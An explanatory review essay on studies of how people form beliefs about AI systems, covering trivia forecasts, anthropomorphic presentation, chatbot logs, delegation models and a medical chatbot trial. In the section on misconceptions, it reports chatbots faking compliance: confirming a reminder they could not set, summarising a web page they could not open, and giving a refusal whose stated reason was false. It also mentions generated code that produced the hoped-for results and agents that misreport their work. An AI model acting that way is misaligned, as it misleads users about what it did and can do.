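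In January 2023, 203 online workers in the United States each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. For the AI systems, the researchers chose question-answering models older than ChatGPT that were about as accurate on each topic as the human counterparts. Two thirds of the participants learned the true scores after making their estimates for each set.

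Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, but expected another person to beat them by only 0.8. With feedback, participants' estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets and then changed slowly. After all 16 sets, their estimates were still about 0.6 points higher for an accurate AI than for an equally accurate person.

The version of the model with separate abilities fitted participants' guesses better, which shows they recognized that the AI had strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together far more than a person's, although the true patterns were nearly identical. This was clearest with the less accurate AI systems. After the first round, participants correctly learned that these systems were worse overall than they had thought, but they lowered their estimates on all four topics,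 including mathematics and video games, where their first guesses had already been too low.

One of Kelly's results is hard to reconcile with human projection. Participants who thought they had done badly on a set of questions expected less of other people on it, but hardly any less of the AI. In the mathematics experiment, people expected AI to do worse on harder problems, but the effect was about half as strong as for predictions about people. Dreyfuss and Raux found that much of this gap disappeared when they compared predictions about AI with predictions by the participants who were most optimistic about people. High expectations of AI may therefore hide some of the projection. Trivia also tests memory, and people may assume that a computer has stored the answers.

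People can also overestimate how much time AI will save. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) compares one group's predictions with another group's measured times. The first group expected AI assistance to save about 68 seconds per task, but it saved the second about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and none on easy ones. Participants predicted that AI would speed up 18 of the 24 tasks, but that help from another participant would speed up only five. People may overestimate the time AI saves because tasks that take less effort feel shorter.

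### Names, wording and reputation

A designer can make an AI system seem more or less like a person, and Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether this affects how people divide work between humans and AI. Participants made 60 choices about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones. The AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easier problems to people and the harder ones to the AI.

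Some participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others saw it presented as a "black box", which the instructions described without any human reference. In the final decision, 34% of the Morgan group handed everything to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best policy was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group.

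These groups had only 59 and 58 members. In an earlier sample of 309, the black-box description also reduced the share who used AI for everything, but it did not increase the share who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think this was because many of these participants misjudged which problems people find hard, so the researchers made the difference in difficulty more obvious the second time. There is therefore better evidence that a human-like presentation encourages people to use AI for everything than that removing it leads to good decisions.

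Critics of AI hype often worry about articles that describe a model as thinking or deciding. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that such wording affects public perceptions in the short run. The main experiment gave people seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, with or without human-like wording. The human-like version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

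The researchers asked about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society. When they pooled the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured wording having no meaningful effect on any outcome except one, for which it was inconclusive. Of the 815 participants, 97 instead read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers became markedly more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, which shows that one session of reading can change opinions.

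The claims a text makes about an AI seem to affect people's beliefs about it more than the text's style does. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments in which 2,702 people read descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Descriptions of sentience led people to attribute more of a mind to the AI, including the ability to think as well as to feel, and to infer that it was more autonomous.

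The three sets of experiments are compatible because they changed different things. Hou and colleagues kept the facts the same and changed the phrasing, Pauketat and colleagues changed the facts, and Dreyfuss and Raux changed the appearance of a system that people were about to use. They also measured different outcomes, and someone's opinion about who is to blame for a chatbot's mistake need not affect whether they trust it with a sum. Replacing "thinks" with "calculates" in a newspaper article will probably not change many minds quickly, though Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that years of such wording have an effect. This doesn't settle whether a chatbot should have a human name.

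None of these experiments tested advertising, so the support here for the claim that marketing inflates people's beliefs about AI is indirect. The claim is plausible, given how much of Norman's system image comes from advertisements and salespeople.

A company's reputation can also shape these beliefs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people about early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini that could book hotels through add-on programs. Some participants saw the chatbot as representing its parent company. Participants generally had a simpler picture of ChatGPT, which relied on other companies' add-ons, than of Gemini, which used Google's own, and they trusted ChatGPT more. The interviews were mainly about privacy, but they suggest that a simple mental model can be reassuring whether or not it is right.

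### Abilities the chatbot did not have

Chat logs are less tidy evidence than laboratory studies that ask people what they believe, but they show what people try to do in real use. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free chatbot, for requests that assumed an ability the chatbot lacked. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot had no web access, could not run programs, handled only text and remembered nothing between sessions.

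The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python, then reviewed the remaining candidates by hand. After removing duplicates and conversations in other languages, they had 754, of which 450 contained at least one of eight apparent misconceptions. The four most common were:

| What the request assumed | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal | Share of users who made the assumption again in another conversation |
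|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot can read web pages | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| It can calculate like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| It can run code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| It can produce images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

The other four expectations were rare. They were that the chatbot would remember earlier sessions, access the user's computer, know the latest version of a programming library, and clear the conversation on command.

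O'Brien and colleagues identified five ways in which the chatbot responded to such requests:

- **Refusal.** It wrote that it could not do what the user had asked. Only 30.7% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal.
- **A qualified answer.** It complied but mentioned a limitation, for example that its knowledge stopped at a certain date.
- **A different task.** A user who asked for 56 to the power of 79 times 9,206 got a Python program for working it out.
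- **Fabricated compliance.** It answered as if it had done the impossible. One user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the chatbot confirmed that it had set one for 2pm.
- **An attempt without comment.** It produced an answer to a sum or a short program and gave no hint of how it had got there.

When a chatbot cannot do what users ask, a clear refusal gives them a reason to stop believing that it can. A qualified answer may do the same if they read the qualification. If they ask for a number and get a program, they cannot tell whether the chatbot is unable to calculate or has misunderstood. A fabricated result confirms the false belief. In one conversation, a user supplied a link to some documentation and got "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page. Anyone who did not open the link would have concluded that the chatbot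 could read the page.

Even a correct answer can mislead a user if the chatbot doesn't state how it produced it. A model can often give the correct output of a short beginner's Python program without running it, because its training data contains many similar examples. The user sees the correct result and has no reason to doubt that the chatbot ran the program. That belief becomes a problem with a longer program, where the model's answer is less reliable and the user most needs a real test.

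This may explain the pattern in the table. The chatbot could not easily fake a picture in a text window, and no user in the sample asked for one in two separate conversations. The assumption that recurred most was that the chatbot could read web pages, which it could easily pretend to have done. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that users who got a refusal may have left, while those who got a convincing fabrication had more reason to return. The labelling rules also inflate the refusal rate for images, because they excluded many cases in which a user had accepted a program instead.

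A request also doesn't prove that the user believed the chatbot could fulfil it. Some users may have been testing the chatbot, and about 18% of the labelled conversations looked as if they might contain pasted coursework. A student who pastes in a whole assignment, including an instruction to attach a screenshot, may not have thought about what the chatbot can do.

Some users asked the chatbot what it could do, which would be a sensible way to find out from a person. But it sometimes claimed abilities it lacked, and its refusals could also be misleading. It refused one request to collect data from a website, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, when the real obstacle was that it had no internet access. When another user insisted that the chatbot could decode a message, it replied that it could "run a simulation of the code in my environment". O'Brien and colleagues therefore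 want developers to convey a chatbot's abilities outside the conversation.

The chatbot's configuration, rather than the underlying model, determined most of these limits. OpenAI introduced a tool for running Python in ChatGPT in 2023, first as an option for subscribers and later as a default. A request that worked in ChatGPT could therefore fail in a similar-looking chat window that used the same model without the tool. Hearsay about "what GPT-4 can do" would not have helped a user distinguish the two products.

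### Differences between users

People vary a good deal around most of these averages. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university in 2025 for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, and 35 of them used language models. Nearly all had come across fabricated information. But 16 of the 21 native English speakers described output that could have done real damage if they had acted on it, such as advice to sterilise live frogs by putting them in ethanol, compared with 4 of the 15 non-native speakers.

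The same numbers in each group brought up a decline in their own thinking or skills. These counts cover what came up in conversation, so they don't show that non-native speakers got fewer harmful answers or were worse at spotting them. Non-native speakers may have had more to gain and talked about that instead. Nine of the 15 non-native speakers justified using the models partly by saying the models helped them compete in English, and none of the native speakers did.

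A single user can also hold two views of an AI system at once. Of the 36 students, 20 switched between treating the model as a tool and treating it as something like a person. One called it "just a mathematical framework" that could not be trusted, but also thanked it and felt bad about being rude to it. A survey that asked this student how language models work would have recorded an accurate answer but missed this social behavior.

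### Why experience does not reliably correct beliefs

People learn from an AI system's mistakes only if they notice them. In the WildChat logs, a user asked what looked like a homework question about the Earth's effective temperature and got an answer of about 0.6 kelvin, which is close to absolute zero. The correct answer was roughly 255 kelvin, but the user went on to the next problem without comment.

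One of Viana's interviewees, a doctoral student, used ChatGPT to write a statistics program and found that a graph stayed the same whatever data went in. The program contained a function that generated the results the student had hoped to see. The student had accepted the code without noticing the function, and might never have found it if the graph had changed a little each time.

Delegating longer tasks to AI agents makes checking harder, because users see less of the work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users about scenarios in which an agent departs from what its user wanted, for example by exceeding its authority or misreporting what it did. The failures participants rated most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice. Participants who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than did those who only found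 it plausible.

Experience may have taught them what to look for. But people can only report failures they noticed, so anyone who had missed a failure would have reported no experience of it. The study cannot separate these two explanations because it measured how noticeable people thought failures were, not whether they could detect them. Participants also often failed to recall the variety of failures they had encountered until the researchers described concrete scenarios, so even a mistake that someone has noticed may not shape their beliefs for long.

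The trivia experiment gave people far better feedback than they normally get. They saw the AI's exact score after every set, but after 16 rounds their estimates still did not match its strengths and weaknesses. Outside a laboratory, someone who asks for a summary of a long report rarely finds out what it left out.

The feedback people get about an AI system depends on what they already believe about it. Dreyfuss and Raux show this with a model of a firm that judges how hard a task is for AI entirely by how hard it is for humans. The firm must assign an easy task and a hard task, each to either a human or AI. If it is pessimistic enough to use AI for neither, it gets no evidence of what AI can do, so its pessimism can last indefinitely. If it uses AI for only one task, it infers the AI's general ability from the results and applies that estimate to the other task. It therefore ends up using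 AI for both or for neither, even when dividing the work would be better.

Underestimation is harder to correct than overestimation, because people who have given up on a tool stop collecting evidence about it. Of Viana's 36 students, 22 had abandoned language models for particular tasks while continuing to use them for others. One stopped using them to find research papers after repeatedly getting fake ones. That was a reasonable response to the models the student had tried, but the student is now unlikely to notice if later models do better.

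Experience is a better guide to what a system can do when people use it often and can check the results. For example, the programmers who noticed that Claude Code had got worse knew from regular use what it had been able to do, and people tend to notice faulty code sooner than a faulty summary.

Even accurate beliefs about an AI system go out of date. In 2023, a WildChat user could correctly learn from experience that the chatbot could not open links. A user who still believes this when using an assistant that can search the web will paste in pages by hand or not ask at all.

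## How do wrong beliefs about an AI system lead to worse results?

Wrong beliefs about an AI system cause harm only when people act on them, which they do when choosing which questions to give the system and deciding how carefully to check its answers. Mistakes in either decision can leave users of a better system worse off than users of a weaker one.

### Accuracy on the questions people choose

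In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) compare a model's accuracy on a test with its accuracy on the questions people decide to ask it. An ordinary test has a fixed mix of questions, and the model's score is:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,t(x,f(x))$$

Here *x* is a question, *f* is the model and *f*(*x*) is the model's answer. The function *t* equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight *p*(*x*) is question *x*'s share of the test. The sum over all questions is the proportion that the model gets right.

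In use, people choose the questions, so a different weight takes the place of *p*(*x*):

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

The new weight, *h*(*x*|*f*), is the deployment distribution: question *x*'s share of everything people ask model *f*. It depends on *f* because people ask different models different things. A model's score in use therefore depends on both how well it answers and which questions people think it can answer, while an ordinary test measures only how well it answers.

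Suppose one model correctly answers every question that another does, and some others as well. It must score at least as high if people ask both models the same mix of questions, but not necessarily if they ask them different mixes. To prove this, Vafa and colleagues imagine people asking the better model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right. The better model then scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1. Nobody uses models like that, so the proof shows only that it is possible for the better model to score lower.

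Their other example is more realistic. Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Users correctly work out that A can only do arithmetic. But if they see B solve the harder calculus problems, they may well assume, by human projection, that it can solve the easier ones. With 100 questions of each kind, the results are:

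| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test with equal thirds | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Questions people ask it | 100 arithmetic | 100 of each kind |
| Right answers in use | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers in use | 0 | 100 |
| Score in use | 1 | 2/3 |

B's lower score in use doesn't determine which model is better, because B's users also get twice as many right answers. The score is a proportion, so it doesn't count the calculus questions that A's users have to solve some other way.

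Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer gains the user 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and not asking gains nothing. A then yields 100 points and B yields 200 − 100*c*, so B is better only if *c* is below 1. If *c* is above 2, B's users would do better with no model. Users who knew about B's weakness would get 200 points whatever *c* is, so the false belief lowers their total by 100*c*.

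### How confident a user needs to be

The same prices show when using a system is worthwhile. If a user thinks the system has a probability *b* of being right, the expected gain from using it is *b* − (1 − *b*)*c*. This is positive when:

$$b > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, relying on the system's answer is worthwhile only when the user is more than 50% confident that it is right. The threshold rises to 90% if a wrong answer does 9 times as much harm, and to 99% if it does 99 times as much.

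Following this rule does not protect someone whose beliefs are wrong. Suppose *c* is 9 and a user is 95% sure that Model B can do single-variable calculus. The user expects to gain 0.5 per question but loses 9. But an error is harmless if the believed and true reliability are on the same side of the threshold. Someone who thinks a system is 99% reliable when it is 92% reliable is still right to use it when *c* is 9.

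An overconfident user can lose as much as *c* per question, while an underconfident user loses at most the 1 they could have gained. Overconfidence is therefore more dangerous when mistakes do a lot of harm, though the losses from underconfidence can add up if people avoid a reliable system for years. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds a similar asymmetry in a model of a worker who can delegate tasks to an AI. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker believes the rate is 70%, the work gets worse in a wider range of circumstances than if the worker knew the true rate. A worker who believes the rate is 60% suffers less of this harm but also misses some of the benefit.

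A user can also know a system's average reliability without knowing where it fails. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares such a system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but people crossing the bridge spend 80% of their time on the long ones, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate an average of at most 6 metres should stay off, even though the 5-metre average looks safe. If they could see the supports, they could use only the short spans. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but people still spend 80% of their time on the longer ones.

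In the second half of this comparison, better information, unlike a better system alone, lets people use the reliable parts of a system that they would otherwise have to accept or reject as a whole. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a later paper by the same economist, applies this idea to organisations that choose AI systems by their benchmark scores. In its model, an organisation loses more than it would expect from the benchmark exactly when the system is worst at the tasks the organisation uses it for most.

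### What people infer from one answer

Nobody can try every question on a language model, so people generalise from a few. Vafa and colleagues used an online survey to measure the human generalization function, the rule people follow when they do this. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model. It drew on 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, ranging from school subjects and law to logic puzzles, and produced 18,972 examples of how people generalise.

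For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages, and after each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick pairs more likely to change people's expectations.

They then tested how well various models could predict whether people would change their beliefs, using 492 new question pairs, each judged by at least eight people. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT ranked the two correctly about 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right scored 60%, and GPT-4 scored 64% after seeing ten examples. People's generalisations therefore follow a pattern, much of which can be predicted from the text of the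 questions. The 81% probably overstates BERT's accuracy, though, because the test left out doubtful cases. Two thirds of the test pairs came from the 1% that the selection method rated most likely to change beliefs, and the rest from the 1% it rated least likely.

BERT's predictions also suggest that people are more likely to change their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average predicted chances of 46% and 32% across 10,000 random pairs.

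People's expectations were sometimes badly wrong. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Meta's Llama-2 70B got the economics calculation right and failed at the arithmetic. It also kept track of who was playing where in one football puzzle but failed at another with almost the same wording.

The researchers ran a smaller study to check whether people are equally bad at predicting each other. Participants judged chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether the answers they saw came from a person or a language model. Their confidence matched people's accuracy better than the models' accuracy. Because the source was hidden, this difference must come from the patterns of right and wrong answers rather than from participants' opinions about AI. However, the study covered only two subjects,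 and 15 people supplied the human answers.

### Do more capable models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues also claim that when mistakes are costly, more capable models can do worse on the questions people use them for. To test this, they scored eight models on how well people's expectations would match the models' actual answers, using BERT to estimate the expectations. The score for each question is:

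$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is the estimated belief that it will be right. Confidence earns credit when the answer is right, and doubt earns credit when it is wrong. The number α sets how much the wrong answers count. It plays the same part as *c*, so each value corresponds to a confidence threshold of α/(1 + α). The researchers rescaled the average so that it lies between 0 and 1. The scores of three of the models were:

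| Confidence threshold | GPT-4 | Llama-2 70B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds but worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a much smaller model, did best. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

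This reversal is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at the 99% threshold is only 0.013, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs with no margin of error reported. A second scoring rule gave a similar pattern, but it used the same estimates of people's beliefs.

It is also unclear what the scores at the 99% threshold imply about harm. At that threshold a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model, on average, on the questions it got wrong. The figures imply that people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, so someone who required 99% confidence would usually have used neither. The score also does not reflect how many questions each model got wrong, and a more accurate model gives people fewer wrong answers to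 be overconfident about.

Part of the reversal may follow from the design. BERT's estimates depend on the questions and on whether the first answer was right, but not on which model gave it. A more accurate model, like a more able person, gets more first answers right, which raises expectations on later questions, including those it will get wrong.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) gives separate theoretical support for the idea that improving a system can hurt people who misjudge it. The paper models decisions that depend on preferences, such as how much financial risk to take. A person can let an AI choose, spend effort studying the problem, or fall back on a default. The loss is the squared distance between the choice and the ideal one.

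Suppose the loss from a choice is the square of how far it misses the ideal, the default loses 1 on average, and a person thinks the AI misses by half as much as it does. If the AI misses by 2.1, the person expects a miss of 1.05 and a loss of about 1.10, so they don't use it. If an update reduces the miss to 1.9, they expect a loss of about 0.90 and may hand over the decision. The true loss is 3.61, so although the AI has improved on every problem, someone who switches to it from the default loses more than three times as much.

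The same researchers asked people to predict how GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's. This supports the mathematical model's assumption about beliefs, but the size of the loss is calculated from that model.

### Repeated experience and newer models

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people rely on an AI as they see more of its answers. The survey by Vafa and colleagues had shown people only one answer and never asked them to rely on a model. In the new study, 240 participants worked through ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, in varying order. Each time, they chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI answer, and then saw the correct answer and the AI's. The AI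 was simulated and was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

People who thought the AI was more accurate used it more. By the study's estimates, believing its accuracy was 10 points higher raised the odds of handing it a question by roughly 17% to 20%. Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next about 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated. Participants learned from the results, but they changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, requires.

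Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. This seems too strict, because participants did not know that the accuracies were unrelated, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. The experiment still shows that beliefs influence use and that ten rounds of unusually clear feedback don't fully correct them. The carry-over is also compatible with the survey, where most answers changed nothing, because ten results in a row are much stronger evidence than one.

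The eight models in the survey date from 2023 or earlier, and there appears to be no direct replication with current models. The closest evidence concerns models' mistakes rather than people's expectations. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks came in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 91% for people working without tools. But when a model had to get all four variants right four times each, the five averaged 85.8%.

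The researchers kept only tasks that at least one slightly older model had failed, so current models probably fail less often on simple tasks in general. Still, a model that answers one question correctly may get a nearly identical one wrong, as Llama-2 did with the football puzzles. A model that is right 97% of the time is worth using if a mistake does less than about 32 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Users who see a few successes and assume the model is nearly perfect may keep using it when mistakes do far more harm than that.

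Unfamiliar subjects produce a different mismatch. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared language models with five French speakers on questions from beginner to expert level. On the topics where the models scored lowest, people's scores fell gradually as the questions became harder, while the models scored close to chance at every level. A user who sees a model fail an expert question on such a topic might reasonably try an easier one, but the model would do no better.

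### Checking too little

Even people who give an AI the right tasks can misjudge how much to check its work. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of this. A worker with *C* hours sets up a project, which takes time $t_0$, lets an AI attempt it, and spends a further time *t* reviewing and correcting the result. The probability that the project succeeds is:

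$$1-e^{-\alpha s-t}$$

Here *s* is the scale of the AI, and α is how effectively scale turns into success on this kind of task. (This α has nothing to do with the weight in the earlier score.) More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker completes *C*/(*t* + $t_0$) of them and chooses *t* to get as many successes as possible:

$$R=\left(1-e^{-\alpha s-t}\right)\frac{C}{t+t_0}$$

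Workers know the scale of the AI but may be wrong about α. If they know α, they review less as the AI improves, take on more projects and have more successes. If they overestimate α enough, they cut their reviewing so much that a better AI leads to fewer successes. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox.

Putting numbers into their equations shows how it happens. Suppose a worker has 100 hours, setting up a project takes one hour, and the worker believes that α is twice its true value:

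| Situation | Hours of review per project | Projects attempted | Share that succeed | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1.15 | 46.6 | 68% | 31.8 |
| AI succeeds 10% of the time, worker believes 18% | 0.85 | 54.2 | 61% | 33.1 |
| AI succeeds 29% of the time, worker believes 50% | 0 | 100 | 29% | 29.3 |
| AI succeeds 29% of the time, worker knows this | 0.61 | 61.9 | 62% | 38.2 |

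The weaker AI helps a little despite the worker's mistake. Replacing it with one that succeeds three times as often reduces successes from 33.1 to 29.3, which is fewer than the worker would achieve alone. The worker believes that half the projects will succeed without review, and at that rate an extra hour seems better spent starting another project than reviewing. If the worker's beliefs were accurate, the stronger AI would raise the total to 38.2.

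In the calculus example, Model B was worse overall only if a wrong answer did more harm than a right one did good. Here, overconfidence cancels out the benefit of a better AI even though a failed project wastes only the time spent on it. If failures also did damage, the 71 failed projects in the third row would make that row's result worse.

The paradox ends when the AI becomes good enough that its work is no longer worth reviewing. With a one-hour setup, this happens once the AI actually succeeds half the time, so an overconfident worker who skips review is no longer making a mistake. The paradox also depends on the worker overestimating α by a similar factor as the AI improves, whereas real workers might notice that most of their projects were failing. The model also assumes that all projects are equally difficult.

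Qi and Wang cite a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster but were 19% slower with them. The trial shows that skilled people can misjudge how much an AI helps, but it doesn't show that they checked its work too little. Qi and Wang present no data of their own.

In this model, underestimating the AI is safer than overestimating it. Workers who underestimate it spend too long on review, but their results never get worse as the AI improves. A firm that pays for each use of the AI may make more profit if its workers are slightly too sceptical, because they start fewer projects and check each one more carefully.

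## What happens when ordinary people use a system that passed its tests?

A language model can do very well on medical questions while the people who use it do no better than they would with a search engine. Bean, Payne and colleagues showed this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). In a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year (cited in *CARE-Bench*, 2026). Among people who use AI for health information, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional.

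### The trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life. The illnesses included a common cold, gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). Each scenario also contained irrelevant details that participants had to filter out. The doctors revised the text until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined their lists.

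Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web before answering) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The trial therefore compares chatbots with ordinary online research rather than with no help. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers.

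### How the right answer got lost

The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same questions directly. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. They did so much less often in conversation with participants, and participants' final answers were worse still:

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
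|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Anywhere in its conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most |

On average, the chatbot named a relevant condition 26 percentage points less often in conversation than when it was given the full scenario, and participants' answers included one at least 34 points less often than the conversations did. Even if every participant who named a relevant condition got it from the chatbot, only about half of the conversations in which the chatbot suggested one led to an answer that included one.

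The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which works out to naming one in at most about 48% of its answers.

Part of the fall comes from how the researchers measured it. They explicitly asked the models for conditions, whereas a participant might only have asked what to do. They also counted an answer as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours long answers. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, while participants listed only 1.33, so participants would have left out some good suggestions even if they had chosen sensibly.

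But participants chose barely better than chance. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those that participants listed. The scoring can't explain why the control group did better, because both groups answered the same question under the same rules. The control group may have done better because a web page about gallstones lists the typical symptoms, so readers can compare them with their own, but the trial did not test this.

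### Choosing a course of action

The models did much worse at choosing what the patient should do. Given the full scenario, GPT-4o picked the best course of action 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%. Participants using the models were right at most 44.2% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the control group. Across all four groups, participants were right 43.0% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

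For deployment risk, this result matters more than the one about naming conditions. Someone with a bleed around the brain doesn't need to know what it is called if the terrifying headache makes them call an ambulance. On this measure, the chatbots neither helped nor clearly did harm. The chatbot users' poorer naming still matters somewhat, because the control group was also more likely to name the serious "red flag" conditions that a patient should not overlook.

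When asked after the trial, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing what to do. Nobody had told them how they did. Other people build their own mental models partly from hearsay, including recommendations like these.

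### Partial descriptions and inconsistent advice

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model, but nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that might have pointed to gallstones.

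Patients leave things out when they talk to doctors too, but doctors are trained to ask. A person who pictures a chatbot as a kind of doctor might reasonably wait for it to ask about anything important. The trial did not measure mental models, so this is a guess, but some of what participants wrote fits it. Two appeared to treat the model as human-like when they explained their choices, one writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another was more suspicious and seems to have withheld information on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against it. Several participants mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

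The models made mistakes of their own:

- In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details.
- In two others, it fixed on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia".
- One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. The participants were in the United Kingdom.

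In one case, two people described the haemorrhage scenario to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

Only the participant who got the right advice mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleed. The researchers present the different answers as inconsistency, but the model was responding to a medically important fact that the other participant had left out. The wrong answer is still hard to excuse. A stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be signs of meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario, and one question about how the headache started would have supplied the missing fact.

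A patient is unlikely to know how much depends on one word. Bean and colleagues argue that this sensitivity to small changes makes it hard for users to form a mental model of how a language model behaves. Some users still corrected the model's mistakes. In one conversation about kidney-stone pain, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the participant steered it back to the right answer. The thirty conversations show that such failures and recoveries happen, but they are too few to show how common they are.

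### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed it

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. The researchers took 236 such questions about the trial's ten illnesses from MedQA, a widely used collection, and compared each model's score on an illness with the results of people who had used that model for the matching scenario. The models usually passed. In all 30 comparisons, the model's score was higher than the share of its users who named relevant conditions. In 26, it was also higher than the share who chose the right course of action.

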